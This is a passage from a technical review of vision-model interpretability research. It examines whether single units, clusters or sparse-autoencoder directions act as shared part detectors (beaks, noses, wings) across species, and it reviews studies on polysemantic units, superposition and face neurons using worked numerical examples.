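2. They found the main cluster of pixels with a large effect and took its centre as the unit's location.
3. For each part, they selected the unit whose location was closest to the part on average.

They measured the remaining error on test photographs as a fraction of the diagonal of the box around the bird.

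| Unit | Parts for which it was the closest | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 208 | Beak, crown, forehead, both eyes, nape, throat, breast | 0.10 (throat) to 0.17 (beak) |
| 171 | Belly, both legs | 0.14 to 0.16 |
| 73 | Both wings | 0.17 to 0.18 |
| 6 | Back | 0.17 |
| 54 | Tail | 0.33 |

Unit 208 was the best unit for locating eight parts in and around the head, including the beak, which it located least accurately. For a bird whose bounding box is 300 pixels from corner to corner, the position it gives would be about 51 pixels from the beak and 30 from the throat. No unit was specific to beaks, and unit 208 is therefore better described as a unit for the head region. Its results suggest that a single unit can locate the heads of many different birds.

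It is less clear how many species this works for, because the errors are averages over all 200. Unit 208 might locate the heads of warblers very well and those of pelicans badly. ImageNet also has bird classes, and Simon and colleagues do not separate species that resemble those classes from species that were new to the network. Their test measures where a unit is most sensitive when a bird is present, but not how often the unit fires or whether it would stop if the beak were hidden.

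Units that had learned from ImageNet's thousand classes of objects and animals located birds' parts with an average error of 0.16. When Simon and colleagues trained the same kind of network from scratch on the bird photographs alone, the error rose to 0.36. This difference may support the argument for sharing, but ImageNet has more than a hundred times as many photographs as the bird collection, so the variety of classes may not have been the reason.

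Simon and colleagues also applied their method to photographs of dogs and found units that seemed to respond to the nose, the head and the body. They describe the nose as particularly reliable, but support this with example pictures and no error figures. The published list of unit numbers covers only the birds. The network was the same, so a list for dogs would have shown whether unit 208 was also the best unit for dogs' heads.

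Newer work with birds now mostly studies directions found by sparse autoencoders instead of single units. Examples include the "yellow feathers" direction in *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) and the body traits that *Automatic Image-Level Morphological Trait Annotation for Organismal Images* (2026) extracts from pictures of organisms.

No known test measures how a unit for beaks or cats' noses fires on other species, both when the part is visible and when it is hidden. For beaks, the bird collection that Simon and colleagues used would already support a rough version of this test. With about 59 photographs per species, a hit rate of 60% would have a margin of error of about 12 points. That is too wide to rank similar species, but narrow enough to distinguish a unit that fires on most pelicans' beaks from one that fires on hardly any. For noses, PASCAL-Part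 has several hundred marked examples each for cats and dogs, but testing on animals absent from training would require new annotations or a network trained without some of the animals.

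## Same part, similar appearance or unrelated things

A unit that fires on photographs of both cats and dogs may be responding to the same part in each. It may instead be giving a look-alike response, firing on anything that resembles the part, as a detector of small dark shapes does when it fires on a coat button. Or it may be polysemantic, responding to several things with no evident connection.

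A network receives only pixels, so even a true nose unit has to recognise noses by their appearance. Unlike a detector of nose-like shapes, it should fire on unusual-looking noses and stay inactive on other things that look like noses. The table shows how three invented units, all of which fire on cats' noses, would respond to other photographs.

| Photograph | Nose unit | Unit for small dark shapes in fur | Polysemantic unit for cats' noses and dogs' tails |
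|---|---|---|---|
| A dog | Fires on the nose | Fires on the nose and eyes | Fires on the tail |
| A black button on a fur coat | Does not fire | Fires on the button | Does not fire |
| An unfamiliar animal with a pale pink nose | Fires on the nose | Fires on the eyes only | Does not fire |

The dog photograph is enough to distinguish the polysemantic unit from the other two. The button and the pink nose distinguish the nose unit from the unit that responds to dark shapes.

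This works when the tester already has a shared feature in mind. Otherwise, the tester can make a series of images that changes one thing into the other in small steps. If the unit responds to something the two have in common, its activation should stay high throughout. If it responds to a different feature in each, its activation should fall in the middle, where the image shows neither thing clearly. The intermediate images have to be realistic shapes, because overlaying two photographs could destroy even a shared feature. Olah and colleagues describe a simpler series for GoogLeNet's curve detectors. As they rotated an image of a curve, one unit gradually stopped firing and the unit for the next orientation started.

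### A filter for wheels, legs and paws

Annotators named one fifth-layer AlexNet filter "wheel" in cars, "leg" in cows and "paw" in cats. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that the filter responds to several kinds of stimulus, possibly because of "a higher order stimulus of which humans are not aware".

One possible explanation, which the study does not propose, is that the filter responds to the lower edge of an object with a strip of floor or road beneath it. Wheels, legs and paws all touch the ground, so such a filter would fire on all three, and annotators would name whatever object part they saw there. The study also found filters that respond to the border between a part and the background, and others that respond only to the bottom of a bicycle wheel, so this layer contains filters of roughly this kind.

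If this explanation is right, the filter should also fire on horses' hooves, bus wheels and the base of a flowerpot, but not on a car wheel that hangs in the air. The annotators judged every filter on all 16 classes, so their answers for the other 13 would provide a first check.

The three names could also be a coincidence. Part names cover about 7% of the filters in each class. If they were assigned to filters at random, about 25 of the 256 filters would have part names in three or more classes, so one filter with three unrelated names is not surprising.

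The evidence for the name "paw" is also weak, because it comes from only ten cat pictures. In the detection test on the same layer, the best single filter for cats' paws had an AP of 1.5, so this filter cannot have done better. Paws are small, and badly placed boxes may have lowered the score, but there is little reason to believe that the filter detects paws in general. The published account also gives no activations for the three classes, so the filter might respond strongly to wheels and only faintly to anything on a cat.

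### Dog faces and a flowered blanket

Yosinski and colleagues noticed another mixed response in their near-copy of AlexNet. The nine images that most strongly activate unit 2 of the fifth layer all show dog faces. But when they gave the network a picture of a cat with a flowered blanket, the unit responded to the flowers.

The optimised images partly show this unit's response to flowers, which is evidence that the flowers themselves raise the activation, rather than something else in the blanket picture. Anyone who relied on the top nine images would have called this a dog-face unit.

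A unit that responds to both dog faces and flowers may or may not be polysemantic. A flower with a dark centre and pale petals somewhat resembles a dog's nose surrounded by fur, and several flowers in a group might resemble two eyes and a nose. *Rich feature hierarchies* reports a unit that responded to dog faces and arrays of dots, which similar appearance could also explain. A tester could show the dog-and-flower unit plain dark dots on a pale background, first singly and then in threes. A strong response would suggest that the unit responds to the shared appearance. If it responded only when the dots had petals or belonged to a dog's face, two separate preferences would be more likely.

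Yosinski and colleagues say the same network has other units that detect flowers, so it does not depend on unit 2 to represent them. They illustrate unit 2's response to flowers with only one picture, so its response to flowers in general is unknown.

### Cat faces, car fronts and cat legs

The best-known polysemantic image unit, number 55 in layer 4e of GoogLeNet, responds to cats' faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Olah and colleagues argue that these have no subtle feature in common, because images optimised to activate the unit contain a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, each in recognisable detail.

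Optimised images are good evidence of what causes a unit to respond, because whiskers would be unlikely to appear in them if they had no effect on the unit. If the unit only detected, say, a pair of round shapes, its optimised images would probably show exaggerated pairs of round shapes and little else. Whiskers in one place and shiny metal in another are a reason to think that the unit responds to each separately.

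But the images do not show how those preferences arise in the unit. Cat eyes and headlights are both pairs of round, shiny things on either side of a centre line. The unit might respond to that arrangement, while whiskers and metal raise its activation a little further. An optimiser would add all of them because each one increases the activation. Methods that produce several images for one unit often reward differences between them, which would make the cat and the car look even less alike. The argument for a shared feature is much weaker for cats' legs, which do not obviously resemble a car's front or a cat's face.

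This case and the AlexNet filter are in different networks, so Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues could be right about theirs and Olah and colleagues about unit 55. The disagreement is about what to assume when no common feature is apparent. Olah and colleagues' own work gives a reason to be cautious about concluding that there is none. Some early GoogLeNet units confused them until they realised that the units fire where fine detail on one side of the receptive field meets a smooth pattern on the other, which often happens at the edge of an object against a blurred background. Before anyone thought of that feature, the photographs that activate these units could have seemed unrelated.

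Looking at more pictures alone can never rule out that a unit responds to a feature nobody has noticed. This can be tested only when someone names a feature and predicts which new images will make the unit fire.

Olah and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence for what a unit detects, using curve detectors as the example:

- optimised images;
- photographs that activate the unit strongly or moderately;
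- artificial test images;
- responses to a gradually changing image;
- the weights that connect the unit to earlier ones;
- the later units that use its output;
- a version of the unit with weights set by hand.

Olah and colleagues use only the first of these kinds of evidence to argue that unit 55 does not respond to a shared feature. The unit's incoming weights would be more informative, because they could show whether cats' faces and car fronts activate it through the same earlier units. Even for their curve detectors, where they have all seven kinds of evidence, they do not claim to rule out a rare second cause of firing.

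"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" describes polysemantic units as a serious obstacle to understanding networks. If a unit with five meanings feeds into another with five, the single connection between them stands for 25 possible relationships. The paper suggests that such units arise through superposition, in which a network spreads features across many units so that it can represent more features.

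### A separate image for each kind of response

An optimised image usually shows one thing that excites a unit strongly, or an unnatural mixture of several. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, developed a way to produce a separate image for each kind of thing, which they call a facet. For a unit in a hidden layer, it works as follows:

1. The program finds the 1,000 images, out of 50,000, that activate the unit most. For units with small receptive fields, it uses patches of images.
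2. For each image, it records the activations of all the units in the same layer.
3. It compresses each of these lists of numbers into a point on a flat map, so that images with similar activations lie close together.
4. It divides the map into a number of clusters that the researcher has chosen.
5. It averages the 15 images nearest the centre of each cluster, pixel by pixel, and uses the blurred result in place of random noise as the starting point for an optimised image.

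Nguyen and colleagues applied this method to the same near-copy of AlexNet that Yosinski and colleagues had used. In the first two layers, the images for a unit barely differed. From the third layer on, they differed in rotation, pose and colour, and in later layers they also differed in the number and kind of objects. The published examples are hand-picked, so they show what occurs in each layer but not how often.

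A unit can have several facets without being polysemantic. The output unit for "bell pepper" has facets for red, yellow and green peppers, and the one for "grocery store" has facets for rows of fruit and for a shopfront seen from the car park. The two grocery store facets share hardly any visual features, but both show a grocery store. Similarly, a cat-head unit might have one facet for the front view and another for the side. Someone still has to judge whether a unit's facets belong to one thing.

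That judgement was difficult for one unit in the sixth layer, whose images looked like a combination of a turtle and a scuba diver. The 15 photographs that activated it most included turtles and divers, but also whales and sharks. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that it may be best described as a unit for "something underwater". They thought the images might be mixed because the clusters had not separated the facets properly, or because the unit really combines different things. Two other methods for tracing the unit's response back to the pixels did not show which explanation was right. A simpler explanation is that the unit responds to blue-green water, as another unit did to grass. A photograph of a turtle on a beach would test this.

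The starting images can also affect the result. The clusters depend on the whole layer, so they may differ in ways that don't affect the unit under study. If one cluster shows cats and another cars, the optimised images may keep some of that difference even if the unit responds to a shape common to both. When Nguyen and colleagues started from blends of two ostrich photographs, the optimised images usually resembled one type of photograph or the other, not a mixture.

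At other times the starting image had little effect. For one hidden unit, a photocopier and a truck both turned into something like a yellow dog, which suggests that the unit strongly prefers it. In another case, pictures of stuffed and cut-open peppers turned into whole peppers. The unit may not respond to stuffing or cut surfaces, or the optimiser may have failed to show a weaker response to them. A missing facet is therefore weak evidence that a unit does not respond to that facet.

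Newer methods look for a unit's different meanings in its activations. *DUNE* (2026) collects the places that activate a unit most across a set of photographs. Each place is a position on the feature map in a convolutional network, or a patch in a vision transformer. One photograph can supply several places, such as a cat's face and its legs. The method can miss meanings that don't appear among the strongest activations. For example, a search limited to the nine strongest images for Yosinski and colleagues' dog-face unit would have missed the flowers. *DUNE* can partly address this by collecting more places, which adds weaker activations and may reveal more meanings.

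*Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) replaces a polysemantic unit with several units that each respond to one concept. But separating two responses does not prove that they were unrelated, because a unit that responds to small dark shapes could also be split into one unit for noses and one for buttons.

### Monkey neurons that respond to clocks and fruit

Neuroscientists have had a similar debate about real neurons. Part of a monkey's visual cortex contains "face neurons", which respond most strongly to faces but also somewhat to clocks and round fruit. These neurons might represent faces as a category, with some errors, or they might respond to visual features that faces often have.

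Bardon, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features*, looked for images that excite face neurons as much as faces do without looking like faces. They used XDream, a program that generates pictures, shows them to a monkey and records how strongly a neuron fires. It then combines and alters the pictures that drew the strongest responses, and repeats the process. The main analysis covered 39 images evolved this way for face neurons and 47 for neurons that did not prefer faces. They counted a neuron as a face neuron if it responded to faces more than three times as strongly as to other objects, after subtracting its background activity.

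The evolved images activated face neurons as strongly as photographs of faces did. One neuron fired about 64 times a second above its background rate in response to its evolved images, compared with 26 for human faces and 18 for monkey faces.

The researchers then ran six experiments to test whether people saw faces in the images. In two of them, people said whether an image contained a face or rated how face-like it was from 1 to 5. As a control, the researchers redrew ordinary photographs in the generator's unrealistic style.

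| Images | People who saw a face | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of human faces | 94% | 4.9 |
| Faces redrawn by the generator | 84% | 3.1 |
| Images evolved for face neurons | 19% | 1.6 |
| Images evolved for other neurons | 11% | 1.4 |
| Photographs of other objects | 5% | 1.2 |

Most people recognised a face when it was shown in the generator's style, so the style alone does not explain why so few saw a face in the evolved images. Bardon and colleagues conclude that face neurons respond to visual features that are common in faces but also occur elsewhere.

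Other results suggest that these features are somewhat related to faces. When people had to choose one of five categories, including "face", they chose "face" for 44% of the images evolved for face neurons and 27% of those evolved for other neurons. Face neurons also tended to fire more on natural images that people rated as more face-like (average correlation 0.44). These results fit a response to things that look like faces better than a set of unrelated preferences. They also show that a response can depend on features of a part even when people don't recognise the part, which is close to what Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues suspected of their filter.

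Bardon and colleagues recorded from monkeys but asked people what they saw, which is a weakness of the study. A monkey might see a face where a person does not, and people's most common one-word description of the images evolved for face neurons was "monkey", at 14%. However, people rated actual monkey faces at least 3, well above the 1.6 for the evolved images. Bardon and colleagues also note that a population of neurons might represent faces as a category even if single neurons do not.

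### Finding what two images have in common

Lappe, Bognár and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Backpropagation for Shared-Feature Visualization*, studied which features of an object excite neurons that respond most strongly to bodies. They recorded from two monkeys, using 475 pictures of an artificial macaque in different poses and a collection of 6,857 objects. Each recording site picked up the combined activity of nearby neurons.

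First, they took the late-layer activations of a ResNet-50 and found the weights that best predicted a site's responses to the body pictures. They then took an object that excited the site and searched for the body picture with the most similar activations, counting only the features that mattered for that site. Finally, they traced the shared features back to the pixels and highlighted them in both pictures.

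Weights derived from body pictures alone also predicted responses to objects at more than nine out of ten sites. This is evidence that bodies and objects excite the neurons partly through the same features. The highlighted areas mostly showed parts of the body rather than the whole. For instance, long thin objects matched an arm or shoulder. Some objects shared no features with any of the body pictures that most excited the same site. The neurons at those sites might have a second, unrelated preference, or the model might have missed what they respond to.

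Lappe and colleagues note that their method can also be applied to artificial networks. There it would be more direct, because the weights into a unit are known and do not have to be estimated. For each image, a tester could multiply the activation of every earlier unit by its weight to find how much it contributes. If these contributions are cᵢ for a cat's face and dᵢ for the front of a car, the similarity is

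s = Σ cᵢdᵢ / (√Σcᵢ² × √Σdᵢ²)

The following invented units have the same total input for both pictures but get it in different ways.

| Contribution from an earlier unit for | Unit A, cat's face | Unit A, car front | Unit B, cat's face | Unit B, car front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of round shapes | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Whiskers | 2 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Shiny metal | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 8 | 7 | 8 | 7 |

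The similarity is 0.94 for unit A and 0.02 for unit B. Unit A responds to a shape that the cat and the car share, while unit B is polysemantic. Whiskers and shiny metal raise the activation of both units, so the optimised images for both could look like those for GoogLeNet's unit 55.

A high similarity alone would not be conclusive, because the earlier unit for "pairs of round shapes" might itself be polysemantic, firing on cats' eyes and headlights for separate reasons. The tester would then have to repeat the calculation one layer further back.

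## Whether a part is held by one unit or by a combination

A unit that fires on cats' faces, car fronts and cats' legs is a poor detector of any of them. But the next layer takes weighted sums of all the units, so if some others fire on car fronts and cats' legs but not on cats' faces, a sum that subtracts their activations can pick out the faces. Testing units one at a time might therefore turn up only unreliable nose detectors, even in a layer that represents noses well. On this view, the search should be for a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the layer's units. A single unit is the special case where one weight is 1 and the rest are 0.

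The kind of network affects how likely a single unit is to act as a part detector. In a convolutional network, the step that turns negative sums into zero acts on each unit separately, which somewhat favours features that line up with single units. In a vision transformer, each patch is represented by a list of numbers that passes from layer to layer, and no such step acts on the entries of that list one by one. A single entry is therefore a less likely place to find a part detector.

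### How two units can represent three things

In superposition, a network represents more features than it has units because the features share units. In an invented example, a layer has two units, and the next layer calculates three scores from them and replaces negative scores with zero.

| What is at this position | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Nose score (unit 1 − unit 2) | Wheel score (unit 1 + unit 2 − 12) | Leaf score (unit 2 − unit 1) |
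|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nose | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Wheel | 7 | 7 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Leaf | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Nose and leaf together | 10 | 10 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

Unit 1 fires on noses and wheels, and unit 2 fires on leaves and wheels, so both look polysemantic. Yet when only one of these objects is present, the three scores identify it correctly. When a nose and a leaf appear together, the scores incorrectly indicate a wheel and neither a nose nor a leaf.

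Sharing units works best for features that rarely occur together, and most parts are absent from most positions in a photograph. Larger layers can also represent more features this way, because random directions in them are closer to perpendicular. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. For two random directions in a layer of n units, it typically differs from zero by about 1/√n, which is 0.06 for the 256 units of AlexNet's fifth layer. Such a layer could hold many more than 256 directions with little interference, provided that only a few are active at once.

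### Clusters of activations on vehicles

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Unsupervised learning of object semantic parts from internal states of CNNs*, tested whether combinations of filters detect parts better than single filters do. They used a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet's class names and photographs of six kinds of vehicle. For each kind, they took these steps:

1. They cropped each photograph to one vehicle and ran it through the network.
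2. At randomly chosen positions, they recorded the activations of all the filters in a layer. The layer they mainly studied has 512 filters. They scaled each list of activations so that its squares added up to 1.
3. They sorted the lists into clusters with k-means++, a program that assigns each list to the nearest of several centres, moves each centre to the average of its lists, and repeats.
4. They merged similar clusters, which left between 176 (for cars) and 257 (for motorbikes).

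A cluster detects a part wherever the activations are close enough to its centre. This is equivalent to using a direction. If x is the scaled list of activations and c is the centre, the squared distance between them is

|x − c|² = 1 + |c|² − 2 Σ xᵢcᵢ

For a given cluster, only the last term changes from position to position. It is a weighted sum of the units, with the centre's coordinates as weights.

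Wang and colleagues scored the clusters on points that annotators had marked, such as headlights and wheels. A detection counted as correct if it fell within about 56 pixels of the point, in crops whose shorter side was 224 pixels. This is much more lenient than requiring an accurate box, so the scores are not comparable with those from the AlexNet test. For comparison, they also trained weighted sums of the same activations on labelled parts. The table gives the average AP over the marked points.

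| Vehicle | Best single filter | Best cluster | Weighted sums trained on labelled parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 38 | 45 | 58 |
| Motorbike | 35 | 45 | 56 |
| Bus | 42 | 49 | 68 |
| Bicycle | 40 | 50 | 57 |
| Train | 25 | 30 | 49 |
| Aeroplane | 26 | 30 | 53 |

The clusters did better for all six vehicles. This wasn't because there were more of them to choose from, since even 64 clusters for cars averaged 40, compared with 38 for the best of 512 filters. On denser annotations of the same photographs, covering 35 kinds of car part instead of seven, the clusters averaged 53 and the filters 36. The clusters had one advantage, because each set came from a single kind of vehicle, while the filters were shared across all of ImageNet's classes.

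Scaling the activations was essential. For cars, 512 clusters averaged 48 with scaling and 35 without it, which was below the single filters. Wang and colleagues suggest that the visual information is in the relative sizes of the activations rather than their overall strength.

Single filters were sometimes good detectors. The best one for car wheels scored 86, close to the 92 of the best cluster. For headlights, however, a filter scored 38, a cluster 41 and a weighted sum trained on labels 76. The layer therefore had a direction for headlights that neither the filters nor the clusters matched well. That direction was found using people's labels, so the result does not show that the network uses it.

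Combining units does not remove look-alike responses, since many clusters also covered more than one part. When Wang and colleagues let each cluster count as a detector of up to four parts, with a penalty for missing any of them, the scores rose considerably. Most clusters suited one, two or three parts, usually ones that look alike. One covered both the side and front windows of cars. Another covered the side of the body and the front bumper, each with the ground below it. A similar pattern might explain AlexNet's filter for wheels, legs and paws.

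The study includes no animals and does not test whether a part detector also works on another class. Each kind of vehicle had its own clusters, which the researchers tested only on that kind. They could have tested the car-wheel cluster on bicycles, since the clusters for both vehicles came from the same layer.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

Clustering puts each position in one cluster, so a patch with a nose in brown fur has to count as either a nose or brown fur. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can describe it as a certain amount of each. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, use a common design. If x is the list of a patch's activations, the SAE calculates

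fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · (x − b) + aᵢ)

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ

The first line gives the strength fᵢ of each direction i, using a set of weights wᵢ and two constants, b and aᵢ. The second line tries to rebuild the activations by adding up the directions dᵢ in those amounts. Training adjusts all the weights and constants to reduce

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second penalises the total strength of the directions, so the SAE learns to use only a few for each patch. A higher λ makes the result sparser but less accurate. The directions also need a fixed length or an equivalent constraint. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty simply by making the directions longer and their strengths smaller. Stevens and colleagues used 24,576 directions for a layer in which each patch has 768 numbers.

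The two-unit example shows how the penalty works. Suppose the SAE has directions of length 1 for noses (1, 0), leaves (0, 1) and wheels (0.71, 0.71). It could represent a wheel's activations, (7, 7), as 7 of "nose" plus 7 of "leaf", or as 9.9 of "wheel". Both are exact, but the first has a penalty of 14λ and the second 9.9λ, so training favours "wheel". The SAE would also wrongly represent a nose and a leaf together, (10, 10), as "wheel", because it cannot recover a difference that the layer's activations do not contain.

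The directions are not labelled in training, so researchers usually name them based on the images that activate them most strongly, with the same risks as for single units. Stevens and colleagues also start from a photograph. They select patches in it, such as a bird's wing, find the directions that are strongest there, and look up other images that activate those directions.

### What SAEs found in InceptionV1

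In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained SAEs on five early layers of InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet). For each direction, she sampled images from ten equal intervals between zero and its maximum activation, rather than looking only at the images that activated it most. Several directions were easy to interpret across that range, even though the units that contributed most to them were vague or polysemantic.

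One unit in layer 3b puzzled earlier researchers because it responds to curves in two very different orientations. The SAE split it mainly into three directions, one for each orientation and a third that responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the SAE, so she trained two more SAEs with a heavier penalty. The maximum activation of the double-curve direction fell, while those of the two single-curve directions rose. This supports the idea that the unit combines two separate features, but also shows that the directions depend on the penalty.

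The SAE split another unit in the same layer, one that detects boundaries and prefers fur on one side, into two directions. One responds to boundaries in general and the other to boundaries with fur. A unit that responds to all noses but prefers cat noses could split similarly, into a general nose direction and a cat-nose direction.

GoogLeNet's units for snouts and dogs' heads are in layers 4a to 4e. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, trained SAEs on all five layers. His SAEs keep only the 32 strongest directions at each position instead of using a penalty. He traced links between layers by removing the activations most closely related to a direction and looking for the largest effect in the next layer. In 4b he found directions for animals facing left and others for animals facing right. These led to a direction in 4c that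 he describes as detecting animal faces, which led to directions in 4d for dogs' legs and for dogs with fluffy white fur.

Bozoukov describes a general progression from animals or their parts in particular positions, to animal parts in general, to particular kinds of animal. This would fit a network with shared part detectors in the middle layers and more specialised ones later. The size of the SAEs probably does not explain the change between 4c and 4d, because the two SAEs were almost the same size. The layers have 512 and 528 units, and he used 16 directions per unit in both.

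However, the evidence consists of examples, and Bozoukov does not report how often the face direction fires on dogs, cats or people, or whether it depends on the eyes, the nose or the whole head. The paper also describes what appears to be the same direction as one for animals near the bottom of the picture, which would make it less clearly a face detector. It does not report how the SAE divides the polysemantic unit 55 in layer 4e. Separate directions for cats' faces and car fronts would suggest that the unit combines two features, but would not prove it, because an SAE can also split a single feature.

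### Directions in CLIP and DINOv2

Stevens and colleagues compared SAEs trained on CLIP, which learned from images and text, with SAEs trained on DINOv2, which learned from images alone. They found a CLIP direction that fired on images of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the patterned pavement of Copacabana, but not on images of Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. The closest direction in DINOv2 also fired on the Brazilian images, but the images that activated it most showed lamps. They also found a CLIP direction that fired on car crashes, plane crashes and cartoons of crashes, but no equivalent in DINOv2.

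Stevens and colleagues conclude that training with text leads a model to group things that look different but mean the same. If this applied to body parts, CLIP would be more likely than DINOv2 to have one direction for the noses of cats, cows and elephants. But a caption is more likely to mention the elephant than its nose, so text may help less with parts than with countries and accidents. They did not test whether either model has one direction for the same part across species. In their bird experiments, they suppressed directions such as "blue feathers" to see whether the predicted species changed.

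Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, looked for directions in DINOv2 that are active for groups of related ImageNet classes. They took the groups from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a tree, with "corgi" under "dog" and so on. For each direction, they found the smallest WordNet group that contains all the classes for which it is active. They then calculated

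coverage = classes for which the direction is active / classes in the group

Suppose a direction is active only for ImageNet's five classes of sharks and rays. Its coverage is 5/5, or 1. If it is also active for goldfish, the smallest group containing all six classes is "fish", which has 16 classes, so coverage falls to 6/16, or 0.38.

| Tested in all 40 layers | Number tested | Coverage above 0.99 |
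|---|---|---|
| Entries in the model's own activations | 61,440 | 0 |
| Random directions | 491,520 | 6 |
| SAE directions | 491,520 | 479 |

Only about one SAE direction in a thousand passed. At that rate, about 60 of the model's own entries would have passed, but none did. A direction that is active for just one class automatically has a coverage of 1, so the clearest figure is the 90 directions in layer 36 that were active for several classes and had perfect coverage. These included directions for sharks and rays, whales, woodwind instruments and warships.

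The comparison is weaker evidence against single units than it seems. The 61,440 entries come from the list of numbers passed between layers, but researchers more often treat the entries of the small networks inside the layers as units. An SAE also learns to keep most of its directions at zero, while the model's own entries are rarely zero, so the result depends heavily on how high an activation must be to count as active.

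Olson and colleagues tested groups of classes, not parts. The activations came from the single list of numbers that summarises the whole image, so they do not show which patch made a direction active. A direction active for every shark and ray could represent fins, grey skin or blue water. The measure would also miss some directions for shared parts. A direction for wings, active for birds, butterflies and aeroplanes, would have low coverage because the smallest group containing all three is very broad.

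The insect study, *Automatic Image-Level Morphological Trait Annotation for Organismal Images*, comes closer to testing the same part across species. Its SAE, trained on DINOv2's activations for a large collection of insect photographs, has 24,576 directions. Direction 4852 fires on wings and direction 13860 on antennae, and the paper shows examples from several kinds of insect. These could be shared part detectors, but the paper does not give their hit rates for each species or show whether the wing direction fires on wingless insects.

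The study was designed to describe what distinguishes a species, so its selection rule disfavours parts that species share. It keeps a direction for a species only if the direction accounts for a larger share of activations in that species than in the genus as a whole. A wing direction that was equally common throughout the genus would not pass. The program draws boxes around the places where the selected directions fire, and a language model describes the contents.

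With three photographs per description, the boxes raised the average rating from 3.15 to 3.91 out of 5. This suggests that the directions often fall on recognisable body parts. But the raters were among the study's authors, and they judged only 30 descriptions for each version of the method. The ratings also do not measure whether a direction fires on the same part in different species.

### Matching ears and foreheads across species

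*Deep ViT Features as Dense Visual Descriptors* (2021) provides the most direct evidence that a transformer represents the same part similarly in different animals, and it does so without SAEs. It compared two vision transformers that had the same design and were trained on the same ImageNet photographs. One learned to predict class names. The other was DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, which learned without labels to give matching outputs for different views of the same photograph.

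The study took ten PASCAL-Part images of each of five kinds of animal. It recorded each patch's "key" in the last layer, a list of numbers that the transformer uses to determine which patches exchange information. It then placed the patches on a flat map so that those with similar keys were close together. DINO's patches grouped mainly by body part, so the same parts of different animals were near each other, while the class-trained model's patches grouped mostly by animal, regardless of part.

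This is what we would expect from the argument about training, since a model that has to name the class benefits from marking every patch of a cat as "cat", while DINO has no class names to predict. So findings about part detectors in DINO may not hold for image classifiers, even those of the same design.

The study also divided the patches of about 1,500 pictures of animal faces into ten clusters. Ears, foreheads and whiskers each formed a cluster that was consistent across animals. This grouping by part is informative because ten clusters would have been enough to give several species their own clusters for a few parts. But position may have contributed to the match, since ears are near the top in most pictures of faces and DINO's activations carry some information about position, though less in the later layers. Position is less likely to explain the PASCAL-Part result, because those animals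 appear in many poses.

The match is also far from perfect. Another test in the study involved finding marked points, such as the tip of a tail, in a second photograph of the same category. Keys from a middle layer, used without further processing, located 52% of the points, compared with 61% for a model trained on annotated points.

These experiments compare whole lists of activations, so they do not show that any single direction represents ears. A cat's ear and a dog's ear could have similar lists because they share one strong direction for ears, or several weaker ones for points, thin edges and short fur. Each cluster's centre does define a direction, as in Wang and colleagues' study, and one could measure how often that direction is active for each species' ears. The study includes pictures of the clusters but does not report these rates.

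Several later methods rely on the same kind of match. *Neural Congealing* (2023) uses DINO's activations to align pictures from related categories. *One-shot In-context Part Segmentation* (2025) takes one picture with labelled parts and finds the same parts in another. It combines DINOv2's activations with those of Stable Diffusion, an image generator.

Rawlekar and Gupta (2026), in *Complementing DINO Features with Image Structure for Part Discovery*, examined more than 26,000 patches and found that those lying across the boundary between two parts are harder to assign to either. Small parts such as noses and beaks consist mostly of such patches. If patches are 16 pixels wide, a nose 30 pixels square touches between four and nine of them, and at most one lies entirely on the nose. A part direction that appears to fire on both a nose and the fur around it may therefore reflect the size of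 the patches. Their method first finds boundaries in the image, then averages DINO's activations within each region. In four standard tests, including one on birds, it outperformed other methods that need no training.

### Whether a nose direction would split by species

The directions an SAE learns depend on how many it has and which images it is trained on. Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) remark in *Beyond Semantics* that directions become finer-grained as SAEs grow. A single "nose" direction in a small SAE might therefore split into separate directions for cats' noses and dogs' noses in a larger one. Whether the nose detector is shared across classes or specific to one would then depend on the SAE size the researcher chose.

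The loss function shows why this could happen even if the network has a perfect shared part unit. Suppose a layer has one unit that fires on all noses, one that fires on cats and one that fires on dogs. A cat's nose produces the activations (8, 6, 0) and a dog's nose (8, 0, 6). An SAE whose directions all have length 1 could write the cat's nose in three ways:

| Directions in the SAE | How it writes a cat's nose | Squared error | Penalty |
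|---|---|---|---|
| One average direction for both noses | 9.1 × average nose | 18 | 9.1λ |
| A direction for each species' nose | 10 × cat nose | 0 | 10λ |
| Separate directions for noses, cats and dogs | 8 × nose + 6 × cat | 0 | 14λ |

The third way matches the units exactly, but the second is just as accurate and has a lower penalty. For ten parts in 100 species, the third way needs 110 directions, one for each part and one for each species, while the second needs 1,000, one for each part of each species. A small SAE doesn't have room for 1,000 directions, but a large one does. So if a large SAE has a separate nose direction for each species, that is not good evidence that the network has no shared nose detector.

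A small SAE can cause the opposite error. If a network responds to cats' and dogs' noses through different units, an SAE with too few directions may represent both with one average direction, as in the first row. That direction would fire on both animals, even though no single unit in the network does.

The training images have a similar effect. ImageNet has so many dogs that a direction for dogs' noses would be useful for many patches, whereas cows' noses are rare and might have to share a direction. An SAE trained only on insects can use all its directions for wings, legs and antennae. The choice of positions matters too. Gorton favoured those with strong activations, and Bozoukov took only the ten strongest in each image.

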